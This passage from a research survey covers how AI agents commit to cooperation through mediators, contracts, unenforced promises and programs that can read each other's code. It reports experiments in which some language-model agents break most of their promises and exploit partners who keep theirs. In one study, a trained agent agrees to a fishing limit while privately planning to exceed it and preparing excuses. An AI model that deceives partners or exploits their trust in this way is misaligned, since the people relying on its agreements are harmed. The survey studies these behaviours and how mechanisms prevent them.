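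The trained agents ended up in this equilibrium, with two of the three delegating and the third profiting from their cooperation without contributing. This defeated the purpose of the mediator, which was to get everyone to cooperate, although the third agent broke no agreement because it had never made one. This is one of the few experiments in which learning agents both adopted a commitment mechanism and found a way to exploit it.

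To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator under two constraints. Let $C$ be the group of agents that delegate and $V_i(C)$ the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when this group forms. An agent that delegates should do at least as well as if it had stayed out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C \setminus \{i\})\right] \quad \text{for groups that include } i.$$

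An agent that stays out should not do better than if it had delegated:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C \cup \{i\})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(C)\right] \quad \text{for groups that do not include } i.$$

The averages are over the groups that might form, because an agent has to decide before it knows who else will delegate.

The researchers enforced the constraints by adding weights to the mediator's reward. When it chooses an action for agent $i$, it learns from

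$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \mu_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward and the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive. If agent $i$ would be better off outside the group, $\lambda_i$ rises during training, and the mediator pays more attention to $i$'s own interests. If agent $j$ profits from staying out, $\mu_j$ rises, and the mediator becomes less willing to do things that benefit $j$. The weights fall again when the constraints hold with room to spare. The researchers therefore didn't have to work out the right weights beforehand.

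In the three-agent game, the best rule for a group of two is to contribute with a probability of only 75%. An agent that stays out then gets 75% of 4/3, or 1, the same as if it joined. The trained mediator contributed with a probability of 77%. Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator does not punish agents outside the group, but only cooperates less when the group is incomplete. For the agent that stays out, this still works much like a threat. It also reduces the gain of the two delegating agents from 1/3 to 1/4, a loss that does not occur if all three delegate.

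The constrained mediator did much better than the unconstrained "naive" one. Rewards in the following table are percentages of the possible gain from full cooperation.

| Public-goods game | Naive: agents delegating | Naive: reward | Constrained: agents delegating | Constrained: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 3 agents | 65.8% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| One round, 10 agents | 15.9% | 0.5% | 96.1% | 82.7% |
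| One round, 25 agents | 12.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Ten rounds, 3 agents, delegating for one round at a time | 66.7% | 14.5% | 80.0% | 47.8% |
| Ten rounds, 3 agents, delegating for the whole game | 99.1% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

The naive mediator failed with 10 and 25 agents for a different reason than with three, where it attracted two agents and lost the third. In both larger games, a contribution of 1 returns 0.2 to each agent, so a group gains by contributing only if it has at least six members. Below that size, a mediator that cares only about its group contributes nothing, and delegating to it is no different from defecting. Many agents would have to delegate by chance before any of them could learn that delegating is worthwhile, so few agents learned to delegate.

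### How long a commitment should last

The last two rows of the table differ only in how long an agent's decision to delegate binds it. In each round of the ten-round game, an agent can contribute half of what it owns, and it carries its winnings into the next round. If three agents with equal amounts all contribute, each ends the round with 1.5 times what it had. If only two contribute, the one that stays out ends with 1.67 times what it had. An agent that decides anew every round therefore always has an incentive to stay out.

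Free riding stops being worthwhile when an agent must decide for the whole game, because it loses most of the growth that its own contributions would have produced. If all three agents delegate, each turns 1 unit into about 58 over ten rounds. If one stays out throughout, the other two's holdings grow much more slowly, and the outsider ends with about 16. This is why even the naive mediator succeeded.

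A longer commitment can also lead an agent to accept an early loss for a later gain. Ivanov and colleagues tested a two-step game in which mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 point and the second agent 4 in the first step, then 2 points each in the second. Mutual defection gives them nothing in either step. The first agent delegated in the first step only 1.3% of the time when delegation covered one step at a time, but 99.1% of the time when it covered both, since it would then gain 1 point overall. A real agent might be less willing to commit for so long, for example if it wasn't sure that the second step would happen.

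Agents also refuse to delegate when the mediator's choices would leave them worse off. In another game, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, the second player had an extra option that gave it 0 and the first player 5. When both delegated, the naive mediator usually chose this option because its total of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The second player then delegated only 0.2% of the time, and both players went back to defecting. Under the constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the extra option about 40%. This gave the second player roughly 1.2 points on average, and both agents delegated at least 98% of the time.

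If the mediator chooses each outcome half the time, it achieves the highest total at which the second player will still delegate. The second player then gets 1 point, the same as without the mediator, and the first player gets all the gain. A mediator that maximises the total can therefore divide the surplus as unevenly as a selfish proposer would. The trained mediator left the second player slightly more, apparently because a learning agent needs a noticeable reason to keep delegating.

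### What the designers had already decided

The agents in these experiments chose from a small set of options that others had written. Ivanov and colleagues point out that in the method of Christoffersen and colleagues, the condition for payment is fixed in advance and only the amount is learned. Somebody had already worked out that the group needed more cleaning in Cleanup, and that picking in sparse areas was the harmful act in Harvest. Working this out is probably the hardest part of writing a useful contract for those games.

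We can estimate how much this helps in the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning, where any payment above 1 for defecting works. If an agent picks a payment at random between 0 and 3, it therefore finds a working contract two times in three. Now suppose the contract can specify a separate payment for each of the four possible outcomes, anywhere from 3 points in one direction to 3 in the other. If $x_{CD}$ is what A pays B when A cooperates and B defects, and so on, cooperation is the better choice for both players, whatever the other does, only if

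$$x_{DC} > x_{CC} + 1, \quad x_{DC} > x_{DD} + 1, \quad x_{CC} > x_{CD} + 1, \quad x_{DD} > x_{CD} + 1.$$

A random choice satisfies all four conditions about once in 60 tries. So the designers' choice of contract makes a working one about 40 times easier to find, even in a game with only four outcomes. The difference would usually be much larger with more agents, more actions and many steps.

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the contract experiments, proves that richer sets of contracts also lead to higher total reward, even when agents see only part of the state. This extends the earlier theorem that sufficiently rich contracts leave only efficient equilibria. But the theorems describe agents that have already reached an equilibrium, and a richer set is harder to explore.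 The designer therefore has to choose between contracts that could achieve more and contracts that agents are more likely to learn to use.

Some contracts don't require anyone to decide which actions deserve a payment. Willis and colleagues study agreements in which agents exchange a fixed share of all their future rewards. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player gives a share $s$ of its points to the other. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2 by cooperating and $3(1-s)$ by defecting. Against a defector, it gets $3s$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if $s$ is more than one third. These agreements do require everyone's rewards to be measurable. Willis and colleagues use an algorithm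 to calculate the necessary shares, so their work doesn't show whether agents would learn to agree on them.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained a system to find the conditions for payment. A "principal" offers an agent payments that depend on the results of its actions, which the principal can't observe directly. In one example, a good result is worth 1.56 points to the principal. The agent succeeds 90% of the time if it makes an effort, which costs it 0.8 points, and 10% of the time if it makes no effort, which costs nothing. In a single round, a payment of 1 point for success is just enough to get the agent to make the effort, because it then expects 0.1 points either way and by convention makes the effort when it is indifferent. The principal's expected profit rises from 0.16 without payment to 0.5.

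They also applied the method to the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7×7 grid. Each agent gets five times as much for a coin of its own colour, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. An outside principal learned by trial and error when to pay the agents, and its payments raised their total reward at little cost. A simpler, hand-coded payment scheme inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues spent the same amount but achieved a significantly lower total.

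But the learner that discovered them was a benevolent outsider, the principal, rather than one of the agents in the dilemma. During the main part of its training, the principal had access to the agents' learning problem, though it was later tested without that access. The agents also had no contract to sign, and they would have had little reason to refuse one, because the principal could pay them but never charge them. This removes the obstacle that stopped agents from signing in the earlier experiments.

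The agents learned how much to pay, whether to accept or delegate, and how to act afterwards. People supplied the type of contract, usually the condition for payment, and enforcement that always worked. When agents would otherwise have refused a contract, people placed them under it so they could experience it. An agent could still look for harmful behaviour that the condition failed to mention, but these experiments were not designed to test for that. The results are therefore stronger evidence that trained agents will use standard contracts, such as an escrow service with an adjustable deposit, than that they will invent their own.

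## Do language-model agents agree on contracts and keep them?

Language-model agents often sign a useful contract the first time they are offered one. The reinforcement learning agents of the previous section sometimes needed forced practice first, because an untrained agent hasn't learned what a contract changes. A language model's training text covers contracts, fines and games, so it can work out from the rules that signing would benefit it. But when nothing enforces an agreement, some models almost always keep it and others almost never do.

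### The first experiments

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) had pairs of agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language in the computer game Minecraft. A separate judging step assessed how the agents carried them out. In one task, the agents mined iron and diamonds, which they valued differently. One agent, Gizmo, could mine 12 pieces of iron worth 4 emeralds each to it, and the other, Glitch, could mine 6 diamonds worth 5 emeralds each to it. They quickly agreed that each should mine what it valued more, then haggled over how much Gizmo should pay Glitch.

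A payment of 9 emeralds would have left each agent with 39, so Gizmo's opening offer of 10 was slightly generous. But Glitch forgot to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, concluded that Gizmo would still be ahead, and asked for 14. They settled on 11 after Gizmo accepted Glitch's claim that diamonds take more effort to mine. Glitch ended up with 41 emeralds and Gizmo with 37. The contract put both resources to their best use, but Glitch's arithmetic mistake helped determine how they split the gains.

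The second task was a version of Cleanup, with mushrooms instead of apples and slime instead of waste. A contract that gave each agent one permanent job did better than one that made them swap jobs regularly, and both did better than no contract. Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave GPT-4 agents payment contracts like those of Christoffersen and colleagues, in which the agents chose only the amount. The total reward rose from 20 to 60 in a prisoner's dilemma and from 60 to 84 in a public-goods game. In Harvest, where agents can pick apples faster than they grow back, the total reward rose by a third, and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. The researchers ran the two simple games ten times each and Harvest only five times per version.

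Flashbots, the blockchain research organisation that supported this project (FRP-38), summarises it in *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*. Several times, GPT-4 agents proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples, then picked those apples and paid the fine. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and Claude refused contracts more often and rarely did this. Flashbots interprets the behaviour as a sign that GPT-4 is pro-social, but GPT-4 may have failed to connect the contract with its own next move. The agents kept their contracts, since they paid the fines, but they would have been better off refusing those contracts unless the other agents' restraint was worth more to them than the fines.

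Yan and colleagues also let only half the agents in Harvest use contracts. The agents with contracts earned 1.43 more per game than those without, although their lead shrank as the others began to pick more aggressively. Agents did worse when they could choose their contract partners and how long a contract would last. This is the same trade-off as in the previous section, since a wider choice of contracts could achieve more but is harder to use well.

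### Contracts, mediators and reputation compared

Tewolde and colleagues ran the first comparison of several mechanisms on the same language models. They used models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two configurations, with and without a reasoning step. The prompts never named the games and gave the actions neutral labels, so a model couldn't identify a game such as the prisoner's dilemma from the wording and repeat the textbook answer.

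The four games were:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.
- **A public-goods game** for three players, who get 1.5 points each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does.
- **The traveler's dilemma**, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
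- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.

In the contract version, every agent proposed a contract, then voted to approve as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals took effect only if every agent accepted it. The mediator version worked the same way, except that agents proposed rules for a mediator and then each decided whether to delegate to it.

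A contract consisted of one number for each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a player receives $c$ points from the other for cooperating and $d$ points for defecting, where negative numbers are fines. Cooperating normally costs a player 1 point, whatever the other player does, so it becomes the better choice when

$$c - d > 1.$$

If both players cooperate, each pays the other $c$ and the payments cancel. The contract's numbers apply to actions, not named players, so a proposer could not add a signing fee for itself. This rules out the simplest way of taking the whole surplus, and may be one reason agents accepted contracts so readily.

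Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that 0 is what a player gets when everyone defects and 1 is what it gets when everyone cooperates. The averages over all four games were as follows.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing partners' past games | 0.32 | not calculated |
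| Reputation, also showing the past games of partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, so the equilibrium result doesn't explain these large differences. Reputation did particularly badly, and giving the agents more information made it slightly worse. The models were also less willing to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. If AI agents are also bad at using reputation in practice, they will depend more on contracts and mediators when dealing with strangers.

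Contracts did better than mediation mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, even when delegating was clearly in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Contracts are easier to use because an agent that has signed one only has to compare payoffs that already include the payments.

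The agents also wrote fairly good contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did, and in the public-goods game 94% did. The group needs only one good proposal. If two agents each write a working contract 81% of the time, independently, at least one of the two contracts works 96% of the time. The agents then have to vote for a good one, and in most games they unanimously approved at least one proposal. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write because the two players are in different positions. Claude's proposals worked 83% of the time in that game, and the other models' proposals worked 50% to 67% of the time.

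Under the simulated selection described earlier, cooperation became nearly universal with contracts, mediation or repetition, but without a mechanism it was already rare and became rarer. GPT-4o did poorly in both cases because it cooperated too often without a mechanism and used the mechanisms badly when they were available.

This is good evidence that ordinary payoff-seeking agents wouldn't undermine these mechanisms, but weak evidence about whether agents would exploit them, because selection only changed how common the six models were. None of them could change its strategy, and no new type of agent could enter. If none of the six had found a profitable way to abuse the contracts, selection couldn't have produced one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing the mechanisms against agents built more purposefully.

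### Why some models scored above 1 and another only 0.56

Under contracts, Gemini averaged 1.06 with reasoning and 1.14 without it, while Claude averaged 0.56. Full cooperation gives the highest possible total in all four games, and the payments only move points between players, so a model that scores above 1 must be gaining at another player's expense.

Claude's low average comes almost entirely from one game. It scored 0.89 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.84 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.81 in the trust game, all slightly better than GPT-5.2. In the public-goods game, however, it got only 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had if everybody had defected. On the rescaled measure this is

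$$\frac{0.85 - 1}{1.5 - 1} \approx -0.3.$$

The six models averaged 1.44 out of a possible 1.5 points in that game, so the groups cooperated almost perfectly. But Claude paid out more under the contracts than it gained from cooperation.

Judging by the published error margins, this seems to have happened in only one of the experiment's three repetitions. If Claude's average was the same in the other two, its margin of ±0.62 implies about 1.47 points in each of those and −0.40 in the bad one, a drop of 1.87. The same calculation for Qwen and the two versions of Gemini gives ordinary scores in two repetitions and extra gains totaling 1.84 in the third. These gains nearly match Claude's loss, as they should if the points went from Claude to these three. This is a reconstruction from averages, not a reported result.

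A few extreme contracts would be enough to cause such a loss. The researchers asked for whole numbers but set no maximum in the instructions. One contract printed in the paper gives 18 points for a single action. An agent that signs such a contract and then chooses the wrong action can lose more than it could earn in ten ordinary games.

Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts, and that the problem mostly disappears once selection has made GPT-4o and Qwen rare. They may be right, but one bad repetition is weak evidence of a general tendency. Claude's average after selection was 0.80.

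It is also unclear whether the Gemini models exploited anyone. If a contract fines defectors and a player defects by mistake, collecting the fine is how the contract is supposed to work. An agent would be exploiting others if it proposed an enormous fine because it expected them to make mistakes. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require evidence of why the agent chose that fine.

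### Promises that nothing enforces

The contracts in these experiments paid out automatically, so an agent could choose a bad action but couldn't refuse to pay. Wyse and colleagues tested both enforced and unenforced agreements in CT-Bench, the board game in which two players need each other's coloured chips.

Each player starts with 16 chips, and the shortest path to the goal takes six moves, each of which uses one chip. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On some boards each player needs two chips of the other's colour. If both promise to spend two chips on the other's moves and do so, each finishes with ten chips and 70 points. A player who accepts the help and then refuses to return it keeps two more chips and gets 80 points, while its partner can't reach the goal and gets 0 instead of 70.

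The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, usually pairing each model with a copy of itself. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only one did. The table gives the share of promises that went unfulfilled when there was no contract, and the two players' combined reward as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Unfulfilled promises | Reward with promises only | Reward with code-enforced tile contracts | Reward with natural-language contracts |
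|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Wyse and colleagues' rates of unfulfilled promises include cases in which the player no longer had the chip it owed, and do not separate these from deliberate refusals. Players probably seldom ran out of their own colour, since they started with 14 chips of it and needed at most six for a shortest path. But a player might have promised a colour it never had, since confusion over colours does occur. In one printed negotiation, GPT-4.1 offers a red chip for use on a blue square.

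The prompt also described every model as a selfish agent that cared only about its own score, so a model that broke a promise was partly following instructions. The rates therefore don't show how often these models would break promises under a more ordinary prompt, but they do show how differently the models responded to the same one. Haiku, for example, broke almost no promises.

The tile contracts, under which software pays for agreed squares automatically, raised the average reward from 0.77 to 0.89. Nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done badly with promises alone. The other three models gained little or nothing. Llama Scout did fairly well even though it broke half its promises.

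Contracts reduced the models' need to trust each other but did not make them reliable at keeping unenforced promises. With tile contracts, players made 38% fewer such promises, but they still failed to fulfil 29% of those they made. In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so neither had to wait for the other to hand theirs over. The average reward in that version was 0.81 without contracts and 0.84 with them. This gain was much smaller than in the version with delayed delivery, which supports the view that tile contracts helped mainly by solving the problem of delay.

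### When a promise-keeper meets a promise-breaker

A model playing with a copy of itself has a partner with the same habits, but agents with different owners are unlikely to be so alike. Wyse and colleagues therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen3-30B, on boards where both players needed help. The first player listed in each row moved first.

| Pairing | Scores with promises only | Scores with tile contracts |
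|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Haiku | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku, GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Qwen3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 70% to 78% of its own. GPT-4.1 scored about 8 points more than Haiku on average. When software enforced the payments, the two scored almost the same.

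GPT-4.1 did far worse against Qwen. When Qwen moved first, it broke 96 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating, so it scored 51.5 points on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen turned down useful trades, and both usually failed to reach the goal. Tile contracts raised both players' scores whichever model moved first.

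In these games the less reliable partner exploited the more reliable one, profiting from a promise that was not enforced. Enforcement largely removed this opportunity. Qwen made no apparent attempt to attack the contract itself, although the experiment gave it few ways to do so.

Enforcement also lowered the combined score of GPT-4.1 and Haiku, from about 132 with promises to 120 with tile contracts. These two models had done well enough without a contract, and the one they negotiated probably led them to waste some moves or chips. For partners who mostly keep their word, a contract may make the division fairer but reduce the total.

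### How the form of a contract changes the deal

To make a tile contract, the two players could exchange up to eight messages, after which a judge model turned their agreement into code for both to confirm. In the natural-language version, the judge instead interpreted the negotiation itself during play. The average reward with natural-language contracts was slightly lower than with no contract (0.75 versus 0.77). When both players needed help, both reached the goal on 46% of boards with natural-language contracts, 61% without a contract and 79% with tile contracts.

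Misjudged moves don't seem to explain this. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 mistakes in 1,155 moves that the judge had approved, though this check would miss any moves the judge wrongly refused. They found a better explanation in the players' behavior. Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four. Players with a tile contract usually noticed the gap and made further deals. Those with a natural-language contract proposed half as many, and they cited the contract in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% for tile contracts.

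The agents seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it settled everything. Writing the agreement out square by square probably makes the gaps easier to see. If so, a formal contract helps the parties understand what they have agreed to, as well as binding them to it.

The third type of contract transferred points instead of chips. Each player could promise the other up to 20 points, owed only if the player making the promise reached the goal. This gives the other player a reason to help, because it then receives the promised points. But the contract didn't enforce promises about chips, and the average reward rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

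These point contracts were often very one-sided. On 39% of the boards where only one player needed help, and 74% for the Qwen models, only one player would receive points under the contract. In one example, the stronger player asked for 20 points for its help, rejected an offer of 5, and ended up with a promise of 18 in return for nothing. Even so, the weaker player could expect to be far better off than if it never finished.

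Tile contracts produced more equal terms. Even when only one player needed help, 49% of tile contracts gave both players the same number of squares. They raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. So the stronger player seldom turned its bargaining power into a higher score, although in theory a player in its position could take most of the gains. One likely reason is that a player can demand points just by naming a number, but to propose a favourable tile contract it has to work out a better route while negotiating.

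When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position, chips and best path, the stronger side negotiated a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when neither side could see the other's situation. An owner who wants a good deal might therefore tell an agent not to reveal how badly it needs one.

Most of these figures come from a single run per board, model and contract type. In a check of five runs with GPT-4.1, the ranking of the contract types stayed the same. But the share of boards that both players finished varied by about 10 percentage points for natural-language contracts, so small differences involving those contracts mean little.

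### What prompted play shows about learning

The models were not trained in any of the games described so far. The results show that many language models can use a contract as soon as somebody explains it. They do not show that the models would look for a contract when nobody offers one, or get better at using contracts with experience.

Yan and colleagues' agents came closest to learning, since they kept a record of earlier rounds and had to reflect on their mistakes after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma they took only about one round to start cooperating, so they had little experience to learn from. In one public-goods game, experience made things worse, because one agent contributed nothing and refused the contracts, the others copied it, and the group stopped using contracts.

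A model that does well in one game might be following a fixed habit that happens to suit that game, rather than responding to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) raises this problem and therefore argues for testing agents in systematically varied situations. Tewolde and colleagues' results partly address the problem. The same models mostly defected without a mechanism and cooperated with one, so they were clearly responding to the rules.

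Language-model agents may be worse at responding to experience. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares twelve models with people in several standard games. People's contributions usually decline when they play a public-goods game repeatedly, but only one of the twelve models reproduced this decline. Only three reproduced the similar decline in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas every model either cooperated far more than that or not at all. The near-universal defection that Tewolde and colleagues found without a mechanism is therefore not typical of all language models, and probably results partly from the instruction to maximise one's own points.

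Training can change how a model treats its agreements. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups of five agents share a fishery, which collapses if they catch too much. In one run, four agents caught 10 tons each in the first month, while an "antisocial-trained" agent called Luke caught 30. When the others challenged him, Luke agreed to a limit of 10 tons, but he privately planned to catch 12 the next month and prepared excuses in advance. The four ordinary agents could sustain the fishery on their own, but no group with even one agent trained like Luke lasted the full twelve months.

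This shows that a trained language model can use an agreement to calm its partners while planning to break it. But the researchers gave Luke an antisocial character, so we can't infer from his behaviour what a model would learn if it were rewarded only for earning more. Wyse and colleagues' games give some idea of what such training might favour. When promises aren't enforced, a model in Qwen's position against GPT-4.1 would earn more by taking the help and then refusing to pay, so training would probably strengthen that habit. When contracts are enforced, the model can't refuse, and training would instead favour other ways to earn points, such as planning a better route or getting a confused partner to agree to an 18-point fine.

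## Can agents commit by showing each other their code?

Qwen3-30B failed to keep 94% of its promises when nothing enforced them, and its partners found out only after they had handed over their chips. They would have known beforehand if they could have read the rule behind its behaviour. In a program game, each player can read the program that will act for the other, so neither has to promise anything.

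### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both instructions to run and a file that other programs can read. A set of programs, one submitted by each player, is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes the program described earlier, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects.

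With the usual payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), two players who submit this program get 2 each. If A switches to any other program, A gets at most 1. A cleverer program doesn't help, because B's program checks only whether the two texts match, regardless of what A's program does.

The method works in other games too. A longer program can contain a plan for everyone and a punishment for each player who submits a different program. Tennenholtz shows that such programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This result is close to the commitment folk theorem, but it covers any number of players and doesn't use a shared lottery.

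The weakness of this method is that the two programs must match exactly. If B's programmer adds a single space at the end of a line, the programs still follow the same rule, but each detects a difference and defects, so both players get 1 instead of 2. Programs that two companies wrote separately would almost never match, so the companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Cooperation would then end whenever one of them fixed a bug without telling the other.

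### Simulating the other program

A program can avoid this problem by checking what the other program does instead of how its code is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its action, but if both players do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, and neither ever reaches a decision.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids an endless loop of simulations by cooperating outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

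Suppose both players submit this program with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on, but each time a program runs, it has a 5% chance of cooperating without running the other. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 20 program runs on average. The last program to run cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players cooperate.

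A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 when the other program happens to cooperate outright and 1 when it copies the defection. This is no better than cooperating if

$$3\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) \le 2, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The limit on $\varepsilon$ depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) uses a game with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, where the limit is 2/3. At least one of the two programs must also have an $\varepsilon$ above zero, or the simulations would never end. Defectors gain little when $\varepsilon$ is low, averaging only 1.1 points at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but the simulations run longer.

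The limit of ½ also appeared in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation held up if the chance of another round was at least ½. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The limits match because each simulation takes the place of a round. A single encounter can therefore work like many repeated ones, which would suit agents that exist for only one deal.

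With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if a program simulates two others with probability $1-\varepsilon$ each, every simulation starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 1.9, so the tenth generation would contain about 600 simulations on average.

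### Proving that the other program will cooperate

The other robust design analyzes the opponent's code without running it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches through every possible text of up to $k$ characters for a valid mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

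DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It never cooperates with a defector, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when DUPOC plays a copy of itself, since each program must first prove that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

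In fact, both cooperate if $k$ is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if they had a proof. Simplified, the argument goes as follows:

1. Write a sentence that means "if this sentence has a proof, the two programs cooperate". Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose the sentence has a proof. The programs can then combine that proof with what the sentence means to prove that they will both cooperate.
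3. Each program cooperates when it finds such a proof. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is exactly what the sentence claims. The sentence is therefore true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a proof of the sentence, so the programs do cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014), which published the first version of this design, assumed unlimited computation. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which a real program could search for. Searching in alphabetical order would still take far too long, but a program can check a known proof first and finish almost immediately. However, the more freely the two sides can write their programs, the harder it is to know in advance which proof will apply.

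The same logic can also work against cooperation. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because a proof that they defect would make them defect, and by the same logic such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it gets 3 points while CUPOD gets 0.

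Agents with different owners may well use different designs. Oesterheld proves in his 2022 note that the simulating program and DUPOC cooperate with each other, but the copy-matching program cooperates with neither. The table below shows the first program's average score against each opponent when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and DUPOC can search long enough proofs.

| Program | Against copy-matching | Against simulating | Against DUPOC | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
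|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching | 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulating | 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| DUPOC | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

### What language models do with each other's code

These designs come from theorists, and learning agents might not discover them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites an experiment by Hutter (2020) in which reinforcement learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not learn to cooperate. Language models have an advantage because they can already read and write code.

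Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models understand strategies. They showed models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. However, nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader, and the test didn't cover how the programs would treat a partner that defected.

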